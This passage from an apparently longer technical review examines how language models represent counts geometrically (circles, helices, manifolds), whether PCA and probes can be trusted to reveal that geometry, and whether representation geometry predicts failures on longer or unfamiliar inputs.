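| None | 13.5 |
| Correct line breaks | 4.6 |
| Ideal helix, in the probes' dimensions | 7.3 |
| The count itself, through one linear probe | 7.9 |
| Ideal circle, without the rising dimension | 8.2 |
| Ideal helix, in three random dimensions | 10.6 |
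| Ideal helix, in the main principal components | 13.2 |

Training one linear probe to give the right count produced about 90 percent of the helix's improvement. Even a helix in random dimensions produced nearly half of it. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the count more precise, and the helical shape adds a little.

Training on the helix also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.4 to 62.5 percent, while ordinary fine-tuning left it almost unchanged. This is another reason to think the training changed more than the shape of the curve.

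### Other attempts to train internal states

Geometric training has also worked on a task that doesn't involve counting. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) had models learn whether to answer "left" or "right" to each of several nonsense words. Occasionally, all the correct answers reversed without warning. A model that infers the reversal from its first mistake can answer the next word correctly, instead of getting each word wrong before relearning it. Training the higher layers toward a geometry that separates the hidden rule from the words made this inference 2.7 times as common.

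Supervising the internal state did much less in a paper-folding puzzle. *ORION* (Gokul and Meher, 2026) trained transformers on programs of one to four folds and tested them on five to eight. Some versions had an added output trained to predict the exact arrangement of the paper after each fold. With absolute positions, this output raised accuracy on the longer programs only from 2.1 to 2.6 percent. Rotary encoding reached 65.1 percent without the added output and 66.7 percent with it. The abstract credits the state supervision with the 66.7 percent, although almost all of it came from the encoding. No version exceeded 20 percent accuracy on a larger sheet.

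Gokul and Meher supervised the content of the state rather than the shape of a curve, but their result shows a risk for both methods. If longer inputs disrupt how the model handles positions, it may never use the better internal state it learned on short inputs.

### Moving the activity along the curve

Copying the circles into Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed its answers about months, but other changes to its activations do control those answers. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked the model similar questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations for each correct answer at layer 28 and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points in turn, moving from one answer to another either along the curve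 or in a straight line.

The model's preferred answer changed in order along the curve, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

A circle with seven evenly spaced days shows why. Monday and Thursday are 154° apart, so the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 of a radius from the center, at similar distances from all seven days. The halfway point along the circle lies between Tuesday and Wednesday.

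Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those it gives without intervention. On average across the four tasks, they strayed 2.8 times as far with straight-line steering as with steering along the curve. The researchers then started from the output instead, searching for activations that would make it pass smoothly from one answer to the next. For weekdays, the path they found matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match with the curve was weakest for ages, the task most like counting, with an R² of 0.47.

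In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied models' predictions of numbers and likewise concluded that effective control has to follow the curved geometry.

These results are good evidence that position along a curve can determine the answer. They are less informative about counting, because the curve at layer 28, near the end of the network, represents the answer itself. Dai and Fan's transplants near the end of a network had the same limitation. A character count would be an intermediate quantity, and Wurgaft and colleagues list control of such quantities as future work.

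The researchers also steered only between values they had measured. Their experiment with a small recurrent network suggests why steering beyond those values could be risky. The network predicted video of a car in a valley, and its activations for the wall at one end were close to those for the goal near the other. Continuing along the curve past the goal might therefore lead back to the activations for the wall.

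### When the output layer cannot use the count

Repairing the count curve would not help if later layers could not turn the count into the right word. Garcia argues in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* that Qwen3-8B fails for this reason at questions such as how many cats a passage mentions. This differs from late suppression in some Llama models, where a layer near the end overrides the count.

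The output layer holds one row of weights for each token, and a token's score is the product of its row with the final residual stream. If the count direction is perpendicular to the row for "7", moving along that direction does not change the score for "7". Garcia's probes decoded the count almost perfectly, but the absolute cosine similarity between their directions and the rows for numbers never exceeded 0.032.

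A cosine that low is about what two unrelated directions would have in 4,096 dimensions, where the cosine averages 0.012 in absolute value. A probe for the token the model was about to produce had a cosine of 0.115. The count is therefore not aligned with the output, but this need not cause an error, because later layers can move it into other directions first. On more natural counting questions, the cosine was just as low (0.015) but the model was right 88.7 percent of the time, so a forecast based on the cosine would have wrongly predicted failure.

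The table shows how Garcia's retraining of the nine digit rows (36,864 weights) changed the percentage of correct answers when the model could choose only among the digits 1 to 9.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Count things named in a passage | 13.7 | 60.7 |
| Count characters | 49.3 | 98.0 |
| Add two numbers | 93.3 | 100 |
| Count items in a list | 57.7 | 99.2 |

The paper's conclusion gives the starting accuracies as 50 percent or less, but two of the four were higher. The large gain on all three counting tasks shows that the final state contained enough information for a better answer, and that new output weights could extract it without changing the count's geometry.

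When the model could write freely, the repair left accuracy at zero, because the model began its answers with words rather than digits and the new rows affect only the scores for digits. Retraining part of the attention layers with LoRA raised accuracy in free writing from 7.2 to 83.1 percent. This second repair is less specific, since it changes how information moves through the whole network.

Garcia's comparison of places to apply LoRA shows that alignment with the output layer is also a poor guide to accuracy. After retraining two sets of attention weights, the correct digit typically had the ninth-highest score in the whole vocabulary, and the model was right 63.5 percent of the time. After retraining the MLP layers instead, the correct digit ranked only about 3,400th, yet accuracy was 96 percent. Each version was trained only once.

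The nine-row repair also did not carry over from natural passages to artificial ones. With rows that Garcia trained on natural passages, accuracy on artificial ones was 18.0 percent, compared with 20.7 percent before the repair. The count directions for the two kinds of passage were nearly perpendicular. Training and testing both used counts of 1 to 9, so the repair was never tested on counts larger than those in training.

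## Can the measured geometry be trusted?

Principal component analysis tends to produce waves from smooth data, even when nothing in the data repeats. A circle or helix in a plot of a network's counts may therefore come from the analysis rather than the network.

An invented network of three neurons shows how this happens. At a count of 1, all three are silent. One switches on at 2, another at 3 and the last at 4, and each stays on. The squared distance between two states is then simply the difference between their counts. PCA subtracts the average state from each of the four states and compares what is left, using these dot products:

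| Count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.625 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.375 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| 3 | −0.375 | −0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 4 | −0.625 | −0.375 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The eigenvectors of this matrix give the principal components. Over the four counts, the first component is proportional to 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, which is half a cosine wave. The second is proportional to 0.71, −0.71, −0.71 and 0.71, a full wave. For n counts, component k at count j is proportional to

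cos(180° × k × (j − ½) / n)

so its period is 2n/k. The first two periods are 8 and 4 with four counts, and 16 and 8 with eight counts and seven such neurons. The network works in the same way in both cases, so the periods depend only on how many counts the researcher includes.

### Waves in random walks and smooth signals

A random walk in many dimensions behaves like this staircase because each step is almost perpendicular to all the earlier ones. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proves that the components of a long walk are cosines and that component k holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first three shares are 61, 15 and 7 percent, so even a random path seems to lie mostly in a few dimensions.

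Neuroscientists have encountered the same problem in neural recordings. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Maxwell Shinn's paper on "phantom oscillations", which shows that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that are smooth or shifted in time. In a simulation from *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, six neurons had identical bell-shaped responses at random delays, and their first two components traced a horseshoe. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count features have similarly shifted, bump-shaped responses, each covering its own range of counts.

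Shuffling the data is a poor check for this artifact. A reader of *the purposeful drunkard*, a blog post about random walks under PCA, proposes comparing the components with those from data whose correlations have been destroyed. But shuffling also removes the smoothness, so any smooth curve would look different from the shuffled data and pass the check. A better comparison is a random curve as smooth as the real one. Another reader warns against dismissing the real curve as only an artifact, since its turning points can still mark real events.

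Some of the evidence for rippled count curves does not depend on PCA. Gurnee and colleagues measured the similarity between counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the full average activations and found that it becomes positive again at larger separations. The staircase cannot produce this ringing, because its similarity between count 1 and later counts falls below zero and stays there.

### A period of 155 on lines of 150 characters

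The objection is more serious for T-Tech's study of open models. To find a period, the company measured the angle of each average activation in the plane of the first two components, then fitted a straight line to angle against count. The fitted periods were 154.7 characters for Llama-3.1-8B, 154.2 for Qwen3-8B, 155.1 for Gemma-2-9B and 177.1 for GPT-2. Every line of text was 150 characters wide.

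The same procedure gives a period of about 184 for a staircase of 150 counts, even though the staircase has no period. GPT-2's result is close to this. The other three models' curves bend round more fully, but a fitted period near the width of the window is weak evidence that the model uses that period.

T-Tech's figures also suggest that the curve is not a circle traced at a steady rate. In Llama-3.1-8B, the angle changes by an average of 1.94° per character, which would give a full turn in 186 characters rather than 155. The two estimates would agree if the angle changed steadily. The first is larger when the angle changes faster in the middle of the range than at its ends, as it does in the staircase.

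Researchers could test whether the period is real by repeating the fit on windows of 100 and 300 characters. The table shows the periods the fit would give if the period only scaled with the window, and those it would give for a true circle of period 155.

| Window | Period scales with window | True circle |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 103 | 120 |
| 150 | 155 | 153 |
| 300 | 310 | 155 |

The true circle also gives a shorter period on the short window, because the fit measures angles around the average of the points, which is not the circle's center when the points cover only part of the circle. The window of 300 is therefore a much better test.

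Ideally, all the windows would come from the same 300-character lines. If researchers rewrapped the text for each window, a change in the period could mean that the model adjusts its representation to the line width.

Todd and colleagues' training experiment comes closest to this test. The curve did not make a second turn on lines of up to 300 characters, which counts against a lasting period of 155, though training had shaped the curve only up to 150.

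If the model really used a circle with a period of 155 and had no other information about the count, it could confuse a line of 170 characters with one of 15. If the period instead comes from the analysis, we can't use it to predict what happens at 155.

### What interventions show about shape

The usual argument for the subspace being real is that changing it changes the model's behavior. The removal and substitution experiments by Gurnee and colleagues show that the model uses information in the subspace, so the curve is not just a pattern in a plot.

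These two experiments provide much less evidence about the curve's shape, because their results depend on where the measured points are and not on what connects them. Removing the first two components of the staircase would also destroy most of the information about the count. Replacing the state for 2 with the state for 4 would change the answer of any network that reads the three neurons, whether the states lie on a circle, a staircase or a straight line.

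The comparison with random dimensions is also easy to pass, because a few random directions in a space of thousands usually contain very little of the activity. A stricter control would remove directions that carry as much variance but represent something else. The damage occurred mainly before newlines, which partly addresses this concern.

Evidence about the curve's shape has to come from operations that depend on that shape. The best example is a group of attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that shift every count along the curve by a similar amount. A single matrix can't do this on most curves, and Gurnee and colleagues calculated the shift directly from the heads' weights.

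### What averages hide

A count manifold is a curve of averages over many tokens, but the model has to act on one token at a time. Suppose the count implied by a single token's activation has a standard deviation of 5 characters. The average of 400 such tokens is accurate to about a quarter of a character, so the plotted curve looks precise, but rounding a single token's estimate gives the right count only 8 percent of the time. If the standard deviation were half a character, the curve would look the same, but rounding would give the right count 68 percent of the time.

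Averaging can also merge several curves into one. Gurnee and colleagues found three features active at roughly 20 to 45 characters. One responds at every line width, another more on wide lines, and the third more when the line is nearly full. An average over all widths hides these differences, which could matter on a line wider than any in training.

A forecast therefore requires measuring how much individual activations spread along the curve, separately for each line width. Spread in other directions matters less if it does not affect later layers.

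### What probes can and cannot show

Smooth data can easily produce high probe scores. In a long staircase, the first component alone predicts the count with an R² of 0.986. A linear probe on Claude 3.5 Haiku's whole residual stream scored almost the same, 0.985, so that score does not distinguish between a straight line, a helix and a staircase.

A probe with enough dimensions can fit its training data without generalizing. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trained probes to recover the year from the vectors for year names. They used 60 years for training and 60 others for testing. When the probe had 60 components, its training error vanished and its test error peaked.

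Even a probe that works on new data may recover something the model doesn't use, because the probe is trained to find any direction that correlates with the count. *The Unembedding Bottleneck* reports that in single-digit counting tasks, the count remains linearly decodable through the final layer of models that answer wrongly.

Failure on larger counts can also come from the probe, as it did on Ait Hou and colleagues' word lists. A linear probe for the three-neuron staircase starts at 1 and adds 1 for every active neuron. At a count of 5, a fourth neuron switches on, but the probe gives it no weight because it was inactive throughout training. The probe therefore outputs 4 for every count above 4, even though the network's representation is as orderly as before.

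### Geometry that comes from the data

Waves can also be a real property of a network's activity, caused by its training text. Karkada and colleagues studied word embeddings, vectors that a simple model learns from how often words appear near each other. In Wikipedia, how often two months appear together depends mostly on the time between them. From this symmetry they proved that the months' vectors should form a circle and the vectors for historical years should form an open, rippled curve.

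Karkada and colleagues' predictions matched word embeddings trained on 2.72 billion words and the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Their theory uses the same mathematics as the staircase. It rescales the researcher's chosen range of years to the interval from −1 to 1, and they note that the curve's shape hardly depends on the range's endpoints. The relations between years are real, but the periods of the waves depend on the range.

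The curve bends when some values are treated differently in the text. The curve for years, for example, has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers at unusual length. These kinks reflect what people write about, so they aren't evidence of a weakness in how the model calculates with dates.

The theory suggests that rare values will be poorly represented, because a model has less data about them. The random variation in how often two words appear together is about 1 percent when the count is about 10,000, but about 32 percent when it is 10. Karkada and colleagues did not test this directly, since they used only the 25,000 most common words.

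Another of their experiments suggests that a rare value might be represented better than its own frequency implies. They removed all data on how often months appear with one another, and the months still formed a circle. Their relations to seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" were enough to put them in order. A rare number would benefit in this way only if it appeared with other words that indicate its size.

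The theory applies less directly to a model's running character count than to the numbers it writes, because the model computes the count from the text rather than reading it as a word. Rarity may still matter. Training examples can only become scarcer as the count rises, since every line that reaches 100 characters has already passed 50. A loss of precision at large counts could come from this scarcity, from the difficulty of fitting many counts into a few dimensions, or from both. Training two models on the same range of widths, one with many more long lines, would help separate these explanations.

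### Manifold measures in image classifiers

Researchers have tested geometric forecasts more often in vision, where the baselines matter. Chou and colleagues trained image classifiers of several designs on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They varied the learning rate, weight decay, optimizer and random seed, and all the networks reached 88 to 95 percent accuracy on familiar classes. They measured performance on new classes by training a linear readout on each frozen network.

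Their baselines included ordinary accuracy, the network's confidence and simple statistics of its activations. Effective dimension and utility were more consistent predictors than these baselines for new classes, but ordinary accuracy was the best predictor for corrupted images of the familiar classes.

Chou and colleagues compared older and newer weights for public models on nine other datasets. Geometric measures identified the better set in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 percent. They report 37 percent for choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy, which was always the newer one. But always choosing the older set would have been right in 85 of the same comparisons, or 67 percent. The geometric measures beat this rule by seven comparisons, all from a single pair of models.

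A simple baseline did even better in Hazratian and Zia (2026), *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They saved a classifier repeatedly during training, connected neighboring activations within each class into a graph, and measured the graph's complexity and curvature. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the saved versions matched the ranking by accuracy on shifted data.

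| Measure | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unevenness of spread across directions | +0.93 |
| Average length of the activations | −0.91 |
| Graph complexity | −0.88 |
| Graph curvature | +0.68 |

The two simplest measures gave the strongest correlations, but any quantity that changes steadily during training will correlate with accuracy if accuracy keeps improving. Graph complexity selected the best saved version on the CIFAR data, but that was the last one, which a researcher would probably have kept anyway.

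Model size is another possible confounder. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared 52 ImageNet classifiers and found that the effective dimension of the output correlated with accuracy at 0.75 after controlling for model capacity. The result also held for transfer to CIFAR-10, but the study compared whole models and did not identify which inputs a model will fail on.

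Some studies measure the geometry on the unfamiliar data itself. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), the most extreme training settings improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 but sharply reduced it on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Changes in the shape of the CIFAR-100 manifolds explained the drop. This helps diagnose the failure, but anyone with the labeled CIFAR-100 images could have measured the accuracy directly.

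### Cheaper warnings

The training range is easy to check if the developer knows it, and in the shift task it predicted the accuracy of the model with absolute positions almost exactly. It can't explain why models with the same range fail at different lengths. The frequency of each value in the training data gives more detail, because a model trained on a million lines of 80 characters and ten of 140 has a nominal range of 140 but few training examples near that length. Both measures require access to the training data. Formal-language theory requires only knowledge of the task, but it doesn't predict the length at which a model will fail.

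Measuring accuracy on slightly longer inputs is a more direct test, but it can give very little warning. In Dai and Fan's letter-counting test, GPT-5.4 went from mostly right at 205 letters to mostly wrong at 216, so a test at 180 would have shown no problem. However, the limit is easy to search for by repeatedly halving the interval between a length that works and one that fails. This would locate a limit below 1,000 in about ten steps, with several trials at each step to allow for chance errors. A geometric forecast would save little effort here, since anyone can generate a row of letters and know the right answer.

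Another option is to flag an input when its activations lie far from those on familiar inputs. *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applies a related idea to images, comparing the connected pieces and loops formed by the activations for training, test and unfamiliar examples. The distance check doesn't require correct answers or a theory of counting, but it does require running the model on the new input.

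An alarm based on distance from familiar states would miss wrap-around, because the activity returns to those states while the answer is off by a whole period. It can also raise false alarms. In the staircase, every new count moves the activity somewhere new, but the count remains perfectly readable.

Geometry could help most when long inputs take a lot of compute to run or their correct answers are unknown, such as when a model must track details through a million-token document. Researchers would still have to develop the forecast on shorter tasks with known answers, and show there that geometry improves predictions based on the training range, value frequencies and a few direct tests.
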